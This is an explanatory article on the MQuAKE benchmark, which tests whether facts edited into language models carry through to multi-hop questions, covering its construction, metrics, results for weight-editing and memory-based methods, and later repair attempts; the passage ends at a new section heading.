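# MQuAKE: testing whether edited facts carry through to multi-hop questions

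## What MQuAKE asks and how it was built

MQuAKE (Multi-hop Question Answering for Knowledge Editing) is a benchmark that tests whether a language model, after someone edits one of its stored facts, correctly answers questions that depend on that fact. In its standard example, an engineer edits a model to name Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson as British prime minister, and a user then asks who is married to the prime minister. The model should now answer Akshata Murty instead of Carrie Johnson, although nobody edited any fact about a marriage. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), a team of five at Princeton and Stanford, built about eleven thousand test items of this kind and published the benchmark in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing.

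### Why anyone edits a model

A language model stores facts in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of these facts are wrong from the start and others become outdated, as De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) point out in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, and retraining a large model to correct a few of them is expensive. The British prime minister is a useful example because the office changes hands often. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, imagined a model trained in 2019 that still ranked Theresa May above Boris Johnson as the answer. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023) gave Johnson as the outdated answer and Sunak, who took office in October 2022, as the correction. That correction is now outdated too. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, according to the British government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP*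 (2026).

MQuAKE concerns only one kind of knowledge editing, in which a new answer replaces the old one. Some writers use the term more broadly. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), for example, includes the removal of private information, which others call unlearning. The two main ways to replace a fact are weight editing and memory-based editing. Weight editing methods, such as ROME, MEMIT and MEND, change the model's parameters so that it gives the new answer. Memory-based editing leaves the parameters alone and stores the edits in an external list, which the system checks when it receives a question.

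Before MQuAKE, researchers mostly judged an edit by three properties, which Mitchell and colleagues call reliability, generality and locality. An edit is reliable if the model gives the new answer to the question the edit was about. It is general if the model also gives that answer when the question is reworded, for example as "Who is the UK PM?". It is local if unrelated answers, such as the name of Lionel Messi's football team, stay the same.

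These tests became stricter over time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and first tested it on 10,000 records from a set called zsRE, each with a fact, a paraphrase and an unrelated fact. The unrelated facts detected damage poorly, because an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects and zsRE draws its unrelated facts from anywhere. So the team built CounterFact, which has 21,919 false facts to insert and, for each, a set of neighbouring subjects whose facts should not change. On GPT-J, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one for 99.9% of the edited statements and 99.1% of the paraphrases, and it left the neighbouring facts intact in 78.9% of checks. Ordinary fine-tuning did as well on the edited statements but left the neighbouring facts intact in only 10.3% of checks.

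By this measure, ROME looked close to a working solution. But Meng and colleagues reported that its edits work in only one direction, which hints at the problem MQuAKE tests for. A model stores "the Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "the iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so an engineer has to edit both.

The idea that editing one fact should change a model's answers to related questions predates MQuAKE. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) states that an edit naming a new prime minister should also change the answer to a true-or-false question about whether Theresa May holds the office. That question is still about the edited fact, whereas a question about the prime minister's spouse requires the model to combine the edited fact with a second one. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and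 colleagues, 2023), from the same year as MQuAKE, addressed the same gap with RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits. In one of its examples, after an edit that makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify Jack as Lily-Rose Depp's sibling.

Only some later work has adopted this idea. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) includes "portability", the use of an edit in further reasoning, among its criteria. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) still defines a successful edit by the three older criteria.

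### Facts, edits and chains

Zhong and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, for example (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). For each relation they wrote a template $t_r$ by hand, which turns a subject into a question or a sentence with a gap at the end. For the United Kingdom, the "head of government" template gives "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is __". Given this prompt, the language model $f$ produces the continuation $f(t_r(s))$, and they count the fact as recalled when the continuation matches $o$.

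An edit keeps the subject and relation and changes the object:

$$e = (s, r, o \to o^*)$$

A knowledge-editing method takes a model $f$ and a set of edits $\mathcal{E}$ and returns an edited model $f^*$, which has new parameters if the method edits weights, or is the old model together with the list of edits if the method is memory-based.

A chain is a sequence of facts in which each object serves as the next subject:

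$$s_1 \xrightarrow{r_1} s_2 \xrightarrow{r_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{r_{n-1}} s_n \xrightarrow{r_n} o_n$$

A multi-hop question names the first subject $s_1$ and the relations but not the entities in between, and its answer is the last object $o_n$. For the two-hop chain (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson), (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson), the question mentions neither of the Johnsons. The model has to supply Boris Johnson, the bridge entity that links the two facts. If an edit replaces him with Sunak, the second hop requires knowing who Sunak's spouse is, which the model must already have learned because the edit doesn't include it.

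### The counterfactual set, MQuAKE-CF

The larger of the two datasets uses false edits. The model gives false facts a low probability before the edit, so a right answer afterwards is hard to attribute to what it already knew. CounterFact used false facts for the same reason.

Zhong and colleagues started from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. They picked 37 common relations by hand and kept only the top 20% of entities by number of hyperlinks in Wikipedia articles, because language models recall facts about well-known things more reliably. They then sampled chains of two, three and four facts from what remained, using heuristic rules to filter out chains that would make incoherent questions.

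The authors then kept only the chains whose facts GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, could recall. They queried it for every fact in every chain, with eight worked examples in the prompt, and dropped a chain if GPT-J missed even one fact. If GPT-J could not recall whom Boris Johnson married before any edit, its failure on the spouse question would show nothing about editing. But the filter also ties the dataset to GPT-J, since another model may well lack some of these facts.

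ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) then wrote three phrasings of one question for each chain. MQuAKE used ChatGPT because the model's questions were varied and of good quality, and because writing templates by hand for every combination of relations would have been hard.

The last step in building MQuAKE was to edit the chains of facts. For a chain of $n$ facts, MQuAKE draws a random number of edits between 1 and $n$. Each edit replaces a fact's object with a random one that occurs with the same relation, so a creator is replaced by another creator and a city by another city. The next fact must then start from the new object, which changes the rest of the chain. MQuAKE keeps a set of edits only if the new chain can be completed and ends in a different answer. It also applies the GPT-J filter again, to the unedited facts of the new chain.

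### The real-world set, MQuAKE-T

The second dataset comes from comparing copies of Wikidata from April 2021 and April 2023 to find facts that had changed. Most of the differences arose because Wikidata's editors had reorganised their categories, not because of events in the world. The *Encyclopédie*, for instance, changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The dataset therefore uses six relations, chosen by hand, in which a change was likely to be a real one. The resulting edits include the one from Johnson to Sunak, which skips Liz Truss because her few weeks in office fell between the two copies.

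Sampling and filtering were much the same as before, except that every edit had to come from the list of real differences. Each instance has exactly one edit, because all of the changes concern who holds a position, such as head of state, and the authors judged that a question involving two of them would not be coherent.

The table gives the number of instances by length of chain and number of edits.

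| Dataset | Edits per instance | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF | 1 | 2,454 | 855 | 446 | 3,755 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 2 | 2,425 | 853 | 467 | 3,745 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 3 | – | 827 | 455 | 1,282 |
| MQuAKE-CF | 4 | – | – | 436 | 436 |
| MQuAKE-CF | All | 4,879 | 2,535 | 1,804 | 9,218 |
| MQuAKE-T | 1 | 1,421 | 445 | 2 | 1,868 |

MQuAKE-T consists mostly of two-hop questions, with only two four-hop questions. It is also easier in that each question requires the model to use only one edit.

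To save computing time, MQuAKE reports experiments on 3,000 instances of MQuAKE-CF, and most later papers use this subset, called MQuAKE-CF-3K. The 2023 version has 1,000 randomly drawn instances of each chain length. Four-hop questions make up a third of the subset but only a fifth of the full dataset, so scores on the two are not directly comparable. The data also contain errors, and the MQuAKE team released a corrected subset, v2, in September 2024.

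### One instance in full

Each instance contains the edits, the three phrasings of the question, the old and new answers, and the chains before and after editing. Zhong and colleagues give an example about the Pixar film *WALL-E*, with three hops and two edits. Its question is where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

| Hop | Before editing | After editing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
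| 1 | (WALL-E, creator, Andrew Stanton) | (WALL-E, creator, James Watt) | First edit |
| 2 | (Andrew Stanton, employer, Pixar) | (James Watt, employer, University of Glasgow) | No edit; the chain starts from a new person |
| 3 | (Pixar, headquarters location, Emeryville) | (University of Glasgow, headquarters location, Beijing) | Second edit; the true object is Glasgow |

The two edits change the answer from Emeryville to Beijing. The second edit concerns the University of Glasgow, which is not in the original chain and becomes relevant only because the first edit sends the chain through James Watt. A model that learned only the second edit should therefore still answer Emeryville, and one that learned only the first should answer Glasgow. To answer Beijing, a model must learn both edits and already know that Watt worked for the University of Glasgow.

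Whether Beijing is correct depends on MQuAKE's rule that every fact without an edit stays as Wikidata has it. James Watt, the steam engineer, died in 1819, and no one can say who would have employed him in a world where he created a film from 2008. The rule makes the answer definite, but it also produces some very strange worlds.

The wording also has a small flaw. ChatGPT wrote the questions from the original chain, and two of the three phrasings call the creator's employer a "company", which fits Pixar but not the university that is the employer after the edits.

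### Three ways to score it

Edit-wise success is the plainest of the metrics. For each edit, the tester fills the template with the subject and checks for the new object:

$$\mathbb{1}\left[f^*(t_r(s)) = o^*\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 if it is false. The success rate is the average of these values over all edits, which is the same measure as the older reliability test. The WALL-E instance contributes two checks, one on the film's creator and one on the university's headquarters.

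Instance-wise accuracy covers every single fact $(s_i, r_i, o_i)$ on the new chain, edited or not, and gives credit only if the model recalls all $n$ of them:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f^*(t_{r_i}(s_i)) = o_i\right]$$

For WALL-E, that means the two edited facts and James Watt's employer. If the editing method inserted both edits but damaged the model's knowledge of Watt, edit-wise success would be two out of two and instance-wise accuracy would be zero. MQuAKE also reports this metric before editing, on the original chain, where GPT-J necessarily scores 100% because of the filter.

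Multi-hop accuracy is the main metric. Here the tester puts the actual questions $\mathcal{Q}$ to the model and compares each reply with the new answer $a^*$:

$$\mathbb{1}\left[\bigvee_{q\in\mathcal{Q}} f^*(q) = a^*\right]$$

An instance counts as correct if the model answers at least one of its three phrasings correctly. For example, a model that answers Emeryville, Glasgow and Beijing to the three phrasings about WALL-E gets credit, because one of those answers is right. This rule is generous, since a model with an independent 20% chance of getting each phrasing right would score 49%. Real replies to three phrasings of one question are hardly independent, so the actual boost is smaller, but not zero.

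Instance-wise accuracy is a reference point for multi-hop accuracy. If a model recalls all three WALL-E facts individually but still answers Emeryville, it has failed to combine facts it knows. Weight editors score poorly on the multi-hop questions even where they do well on single facts. A model can also be right for a bad reason, since multi-hop accuracy depends only on the final answer. A model edited so that it placed every headquarters in Beijing would answer the WALL-E question correctly, and none of the three metrics would reveal the problem because none checks unrelated facts.

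For the instance-wise and multi-hop metrics, MQuAKE includes worked examples in the prompt so that the model replies in a usable format. It measures multi-hop accuracy a second time with chain-of-thought prompting, where the examples lead the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For the WALL-E question, those steps would name James Watt and the University of Glasgow before the model answers Beijing. The weight editors never train on the multi-hop questions. They receive each edit as a template sentence and the new object that completes it.

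The edits and questions can be run one instance at a time, with a fresh copy of the model for each, so that the model never has more than four edits. In the k-edited setting, the tester applies the edits of $k$ instances together and then asks the questions of all $k$. On the MQuAKE-CF subset, $k$ is 1, 100, 1,000 or 3,000, and on MQuAKE-T it is 1, 100, 500 or 1,868, the whole dataset. The large values are closer to maintaining a deployed model with a backlog of corrections, and they suit methods such as MEMIT, which was designed to make thousands of edits at once. They also let instances interfere with each other. When $k$ is 3,000, the model must answer "Beijing" to the WALL-E question after also receiving the edits of 2,999 other instances, any of which might concern James Watt.

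## Tests of models with edited weights

Zhong and colleagues ran MQuAKE on GPT-J and on Vicuna-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, after editing each with fine-tuning, MEND, ROME or MEMIT. The edited models did badly on the multi-hop questions whichever method was used. Later experiments inside the models suggest that the edits sit where a model retrieves a fact if the text names the fact's subject. Multi-hop questions often don't name it, which may explain the poor results.

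### How the four methods change a model

Both models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J). Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network, which transforms each token's vector separately.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights by gradient descent until the model completes the template sentence with the new object. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned only one layer (21 in GPT-J, 31 in Vicuna) and limited how far its weights could move. MEND starts from the same gradient but uses a second network, trained in advance, to convert it into a weight update.

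ROME treats part of a feedforward network as a lookup table. The network's second weight matrix $W$ receives one vector, the key, and returns another, the value. Meng and colleagues assumed that the key at the last token of a subject, such as "United Kingdom", encodes that subject, and that the value carries facts about it. To edit a fact, ROME gives that one key a new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

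Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix and $k_*$ is the subject's key, averaged over several texts with random words in front of the subject. The vector $v_*$ is a value that makes the model produce the new object. ROME finds it by gradient descent, with a penalty on changes to the model's continuation of "United Kingdom is a". The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C = KK^{\top}$.

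The added term is a column times a row, a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name (Rank-One Model Editing). Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $v_* - Wk_*$ times the factor

$$\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}$$

This factor should be small when $k$ has little in common with $k_*$, which is how ROME avoids changing unrelated facts. But the edit also has little effect unless a key resembling $k_*$ reaches the edited layer.

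MEMIT applies the same idea to many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, 5 to 9 in Vicuna.

### Scores before and after editing

The table gives the results on MQuAKE-CF-3K in percent. Each instance uses a fresh copy of the model. The old answers count as correct in the rows for unedited models, and the new answers do in the other rows.

| Model | Method | Edit-wise success | Instance-wise accuracy | Multi-hop accuracy | Multi-hop, chain-of-thought |
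|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Unedited | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-J | MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | Unedited | – | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | Fine-tuning | 21.7 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | MEND | 69.2 | 48.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
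| Vicuna-7B | ROME | 99.7 | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | MEMIT | 95.8 | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

After editing with ROME, GPT-J recalls 88.3% of the edits but answers 7.4% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 40.5% before editing. With MEMIT, it recalls more edits but does no better on the questions. These figures are from the September 2024 revision. In the 2023 version, the score was 43.4% before editing and 7.6% after editing with ROME, so correcting the data barely changed the result for weight editing.

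ROME raises Vicuna's instance-wise accuracy from 62.4% to 92.1%. This increase was possible because the GPT-J filter did not ensure that Vicuna knew the original facts. Edits make up about 71% of the facts in the new chains, so ROME supplied most of the facts Vicuna needed. Even so, Vicuna answered only 6.9% of the multi-hop questions correctly.

Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changes the unedited GPT-J's score. Zhong and colleagues describe its benefit to the edited models as slight. That is fair for the model edited by fine-tuning but not for the one edited with ROME, whose score rises from 7.4% to 19.9%.

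The authors tested only GPT-J on MQuAKE-T, the real-world set, because Vicuna is recent enough that it could have seen the new facts in training. ROME and MEMIT both recalled 100% of the edits but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions. Chain-of-thought prompting raised this to 11.3% for ROME and 4.8% for MEMIT. MEND scored 38.2% with the same prompting, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%. The authors guess that MEND is particularly good at editing certain relations, such as head of state, but they did not test this. The comparison slightly favors the unedited model, because its answers also counted as correct if they matched any outdated answer on a list generated by GPT-3.5.

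MEND did much worse on MQuAKE-T when more edits were applied together. Its score fell to 17.4% when Zhong and colleagues applied the edits of 100 instances at once, and to 4.6% with all 1,868. MEMIT's score fell from 4.8% to zero. The decline was gentler on MQuAKE-CF-3K, where MEMIT fell from 11.8% with one instance to 5.4% with 3,000, and MEND fell from 11.7% to 6.1%.

### Are the edits "hard coded"?

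Zhong and colleagues concluded that the editing methods are "hard coding" facts into the model by changing weights locally, without enabling the model to reason with those facts. A rough calculation helps to test this. Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in every chain and answered 40.5% of the questions. After editing with ROME, it can recall every fact in 84.6% of the new chains. If it combined new facts as often as old ones, it should score about 0.846 × 40.5%, or 34%, but it scores 7.4%.

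The calculation assumes that the 40.5% came from combining facts, but some of it probably didn't. Before editing, GPT-J with chain-of-thought prompting answered 39.5% of two-hop questions, 31.1% of three-hop questions and 52.4% of four-hop questions. A model that worked through each chain should do worst on the longest ones. The sample four-hop questions in the paper have the answers Asia, English and Washington, D.C., which are easy to guess. The expected 34% is therefore likely too high, but it would have to be several times too high to explain the gap.

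Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, scored an unedited GPT-J on the new answers, and it got 7.7% of them right, presumably by luck. This figure comes from a separate run and may not be exactly comparable with the one for the edited models. Still, it suggests that when GPT-J has to answer directly, editing it with ROME or MEMIT makes it hardly more likely to give the new answer.

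The chain-of-thought results look different once Zhong and colleagues split them by the number of hops (GPT-J, in percent):

| Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.5 | 31.1 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 11.3 | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| ROME | 37.3 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| MEMIT | 23.3 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

On two-hop questions, ROME comes within about two points of the unedited model. This result is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "hard coded", because writing out the steps wouldn't help if GPT-J could only repeat the edited sentence. Once the model has written down the bridge entity, the next step is an ordinary question about a named subject, and the edit works on such questions.

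Forgotten edits can't account for all of the drop to 10.0% on three-hop questions. Even if every instance in which ROME failed to insert or preserve a fact were a three-hop one, GPT-J would still recall all the facts in 59% of the three-hop chains. If it combined them at the same rate as before editing, it would score about 18%. Longer chains also tend to contain more edits, and ROME's score falls from 26.5% with two edits to 8.2% with three, but the breakdown does not separate the effect of extra edits from that of extra hops.

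### Why a second hop misses the edit

To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues compared how GPT-J recalls the same fact in a single-hop prompt and as the second hop of a two-hop prompt. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at a middle layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. In two-hop prompts, the bridge entity became most prominent at the final token around layers 15 to 17, and the answer followed at layers 21 to 24. In single-hop prompts, the subject had no such peak.

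A peak alone doesn't show that the model uses the bridge entity, so the researchers changed the vector at the final token to make the bridge entity as improbable as possible. This clearly lowered the probability of the answer at layers 17 to 19, while suppressing a random word had no effect. Repeating the test on the output of the feedforward networks gave an effect at layers 17 to 21. For single-hop questions, Meng and colleagues had located recall in early layers, at the subject's token. The model thus seems to recall that Madrid is Spain's capital in early layers when the prompt mentions Spain, but in later layers when it has to infer Spain from a question about Picasso.

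In *CaKE*, Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of the bridge entity in newer models. For a question about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, they replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China and checked whether the answer became the renminbi. Such swaps changed the answer as expected in 85% of cases in LLaMA3-8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

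If this account is right, an edit to the early layers should work when the edited fact is the first hop and fail when it is the second. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction with PMET, a relative of ROME, applied to layers 3 to 8. GPT-J answered 64.3% of questions correctly when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the same two groups. The failure on later hops explains much of why scores are low on MQuAKE-CF-3K, where 64% of instances have two or more edits and so have at least one edited fact after the first hop.

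He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, moved ROME's edit to different layers of GPT-J and also copied the same edit into several layers. They used 240 two-hop questions with the first hop edited and 359 with the second hop edited, and prompted for direct answers. Specificity, in the last column, is the share of neighbouring facts in CounterFact that an edit leaves unchanged.

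| Edited layers | First hop edited | Second hop edited | Average | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 10, 20 | 27.9 | 12.5 | 20.2 | 50.8 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17, 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The single-layer rows change in opposite directions, as the account predicts. Late edits help the second hop only a little because they often fail when the question is reworded. With edits at layer 20, the model recalled the edited second-hop fact in 28.1% of reworded questions, against 79.7% at layer 5. He and colleagues traced this to the keys. ROME's formula depends on the subject's key being similar in the original wording and in a rewording, but the average cosine similarity between the two was about 0.8 at layer 5 and 0.5 at layer 25.

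Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern. ROME in LLaMA3-8B scored 16.7% with the first hop edited and 7.8% with the second. WISE, which edits late layers, scored 49.9% and 67.4%, respectively.

Depth explains only part of the failures, since GPT-J still gets most questions wrong when the first hop is edited at layer 5. It often gives the bridge entity as its final answer. When He and colleagues barred that entity from the output, the number of correct answers rose from 85 to 121, compared with a rise from 121 to 125 for the unedited model. ROME seems to make the model so likely to output the new object that it gives that instead of the correct answer.

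### Attempts at repair

Copying the edit into six layers raises the average score from 16.1% to 31.6%, but specificity drops from 76.3% to 17.0%, which is a reason to doubt the gain. The gain comes entirely from questions whose second hop was edited, where the correct answer is the edited object. A model that gave this object in response to almost any prompt would do well on these questions. GPT-J may have moved some way towards doing this, since most neighbouring facts were overwritten.

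IFMET, which Zhang and colleagues built on their findings, first edits layers 3 to 8 in the usual way. It then edits layers 16 to 20 using a two-hop prompt in which the edited fact comes second. For example, to change Spain's capital to Hartford, the second stage uses the prompt "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On MQuAKE-CF-3K with chain-of-thought prompting, IFMET reached 31.0% multi-hop accuracy, compared with 17.0% for PMET.

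The gain depends on combining two-hop prompts with edits to deep layers. On a smaller subset, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET 28.4%, but two-hop prompts applied to early layers gave 15.1%, and single-hop prompts applied to deep layers gave 17.7%. Specificity fell from 78.6% to 69.9%, a much smaller loss than six copies of a ROME edit cause. The extra prompts come from Wikidata and use MQuAKE's relations, so some may repeat the chains that the benchmark tests. In LLaMA-2, however, prompts that the model generated itself worked almost as well (26.9% against 28.4%).

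Another way to repair these edits is to suppress the old fact. After a ROME edit, He and colleagues still found the original answer among the model's ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multi-hop Reasoning through Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Model Editing*, showed that GPT-J returns to the old multi-hop answer more often when more of the old fact remains. Their method, KELE, adds a term to ROME's search for $v_*$ that lowers the old object's ranking. On GPT-J, KELE scored 24.0% averaged over three styles of prompting, compared with 14.6% for ROME. With chain-of-thought prompting alone, KELE scored 43.2% and ROME 27.5%.

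Those numbers aren't comparable with the ones above, because the KELE paper averaged over the three phrasings of each question instead of accepting any one correct answer. That rule is stricter, yet the paper's ROME baseline with chain-of-thought prompting is higher than Zhong and colleagues' 19.9%, so the set-ups must differ in other ways too. KELE also edited layer 12 while ROME kept its original settings, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from erasing the old fact.

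Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, treated the failure to update related facts and the corruption of other facts as one problem. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J on RippleEdits, the benchmark by Cohen and colleagues. On average, 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed did, but edits also corrupted 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Their method, JNO, chooses the new values for an edit and its related facts together, penalises changes likely to affect facts worth keeping, and refuses edits that look unsafe. On LLaMA3-8B, it raised the three scores for related facts by 7% to 18% relative to the best rival, but its success rate on the edits themselves was 96.2%, below the best rival's 99.2%. These scores don't measure multi-hop accuracy and are weak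 evidence of how JNO would do on MQuAKE's longer chains.

Yao and colleagues trained the model to use the new fact instead of calculating a weight change for a chosen layer. For each edit, their method, CaKE, has another language model write plain statements of the fact and small puzzles that depend on it. If the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, in one puzzle Japan is on page 6 of a book and China is on page 72, and the model must give the page where that person's country appears. CaKE trains on this material with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs little compute because it trains only small added matrices, here in every layer. The table shows multi-hop accuracy on the corrected MQuAKE-CF-3K, in percent.

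| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 28.6 | 39.5 | 37.7 |
| ROME | 15.5 | 8.8 | – |
| MEMIT | 10.0 | 9.6 | – |
| IFMET | 36.5 | 24.5 | – |
| LoRA without the puzzles | 24.6 | 25.9 | 50.2 |
| CaKE | 57.1 | 63.1 | 63.3 |

CaKE is the only method here that beats the unedited model in all three columns. Some of its advantage may come from the general practice at combining facts that the puzzles also provide, rather than from better storage of the new facts. The edited models scored about the same as before on general benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but these benchmarks would not reveal damage to neighbouring facts.

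The 70-billion-parameter column matters because the other experiments all used models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and much of the work on models' internals used GPT-J, which dates from 2021. LoRA without the puzzles scores twice as high on the large LLaMA3 as on the small one, so at least part of the trouble with edited weights may lessen as models grow. Yao and colleagues lacked the computing power to run ROME or MEMIT on the large model, so it is unknown whether these methods still fail on second hops at that size or in today's leading models.

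## Tests of methods that keep edits in a memory

Weight edits often fail when a question does not name the subject of the edited fact. MeLLo, which Zhong and colleagues published with the benchmark, keeps edits in an external list and avoids this problem by having the model split the question into subquestions that each name their subject. With GPT-J, MeLLo answers 38.9% of the questions in MQuAKE-CF-3K when the list holds one instance's edits, close to the 40.5% that GPT-J answered before any editing. When the list holds the edits of all 3,000 instances, MeLLo answers 14.2%.

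### How MeLLo works

MeLLo turns each edit into a sentence using the hand-written templates. An existing retrieval model, Contriever, converts every sentence into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. To answer a question, MeLLo repeats four steps:

1. The language model writes the next subquestion.
2. It gives a tentative answer from its own knowledge.
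3. Contriever embeds the subquestion and returns the closest edit in the list.
4. The language model judges whether that edit contradicts the tentative answer. If it does, the model takes the answer from the edit, and otherwise it keeps its own.

MeLLo feeds each accepted answer into the next subquestion until the model gives a final answer. It needs no training, only a prompt with four worked examples. An earlier memory-based method, SERAC, trained extra models to decide when an edit applies.

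The paper illustrates the loop with a question about the capital of the country of which Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen.

| Subquestion | Tentative answer | Closest edit | Contradiction? | Accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Ivanka Trump's spouse? | Jared Kushner | David Cameron is married to Samantha Cameron | No | Jared Kushner |
| What is Jared Kushner's country of citizenship? | United States | Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada | Yes | Canada |
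| What is the capital of Canada? | Ottawa | The capital of the United States is Seattle | No | Ottawa |

Contriever always returns an edit, even if none is relevant, so the model has to ignore the Camerons' marriage in the first round. In the third round, it rightly ignores an edit that makes Seattle the capital of the United States. If it had missed the edit about Canada in the second round, it would have asked for the capital of the United States, and the Seattle edit would have led it to the wrong answer.

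### MeLLo's scores and the retrieval problem

The table shows multi-hop accuracy in percent for different values of *k*, the number of instances whose edits are in the list.

| Dataset | *k* | GPT-J | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 1 | 38.9 | 38.7 | 52.1 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 100 | 20.3 | 13.1 | 35.3 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 1,000 | 15.6 | 10.3 | 31.8 |
| MQuAKE-CF-3K | 3,000 | 14.2 | 10.0 | 30.9 |
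| MQuAKE-T | 1 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 91.1 |
| MQuAKE-T | 100 | 45.7 | 56.3 | 87.4 |
| MQuAKE-T | 500 | 33.8 | 52.6 | 86.2 |
| MQuAKE-T | 1,868 | 30.7 | 51.3 | 85.5 |

The GPT-3.5 column combines two models, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on MQuAKE-CF-3K and text-davinci-003 on MQuAKE-T. With GPT-J, MeLLo beats the weight editors at every *k*.

Much of the decline on MQuAKE-CF-3K comes from retrieval. Zhong and colleagues counted how often MeLLo with GPT-3.5 retrieved every edit that an instance needed. This share fell from 88.1% at *k* = 1 to 68.5%, 62.0% and then 59.7% at *k* = 3,000. From *k* = 100 onwards, accuracy falls in proportion, staying at about 52% of the retrieval figure. But retrieval can't be the only problem, because at *k* = 1 MeLLo misses a needed edit in 12% of instances and gets 48% of all instances wrong. The other failures could come from poor subquestions, misjudged contradictions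 or facts that GPT-3.5 doesn't know.

The paper also states that MeLLo answers 73.1% of the questions for which it retrieves all the edits. That can't be true with the revised figures, because 52.1% divided by 88.1% is only 59%. The 73.1% fits the 2023 version, where the two figures were 68.7% and 93.6%, so it was probably left over from that version.

The revision changed MeLLo's scores far more than those of the weight editors. At *k* = 1, GPT-J rose from 20.3% to 38.9% and Vicuna from 20.3% to 38.7%, while GPT-3.5 fell from 68.7% to 52.1%. The fall is weak evidence about the data, because the GPT-3.5 model also changed, from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The rises are harder to explain. The revised subset has fewer four-hop questions, but this could have raised 20.3% to about 23% at most if accuracy at each chain length had stayed the same. Conflicts between instances can't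 explain the rises either, since they don't arise at *k* = 1.

Retrieval is easier on MQuAKE-T because many instances share an edit. In *PokeMQA*, Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) counted 96 different edits there, compared with 2,786 in the 2023 version of MQuAKE-CF-3K. GPT-3.5 loses less than six points between the smallest and largest *k*, but GPT-J loses 55. Contriever searches the same 96 sentences for both, so GPT-J's losses probably come mostly from its subquestions and judgements.

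### Right answers from wrong reasoning

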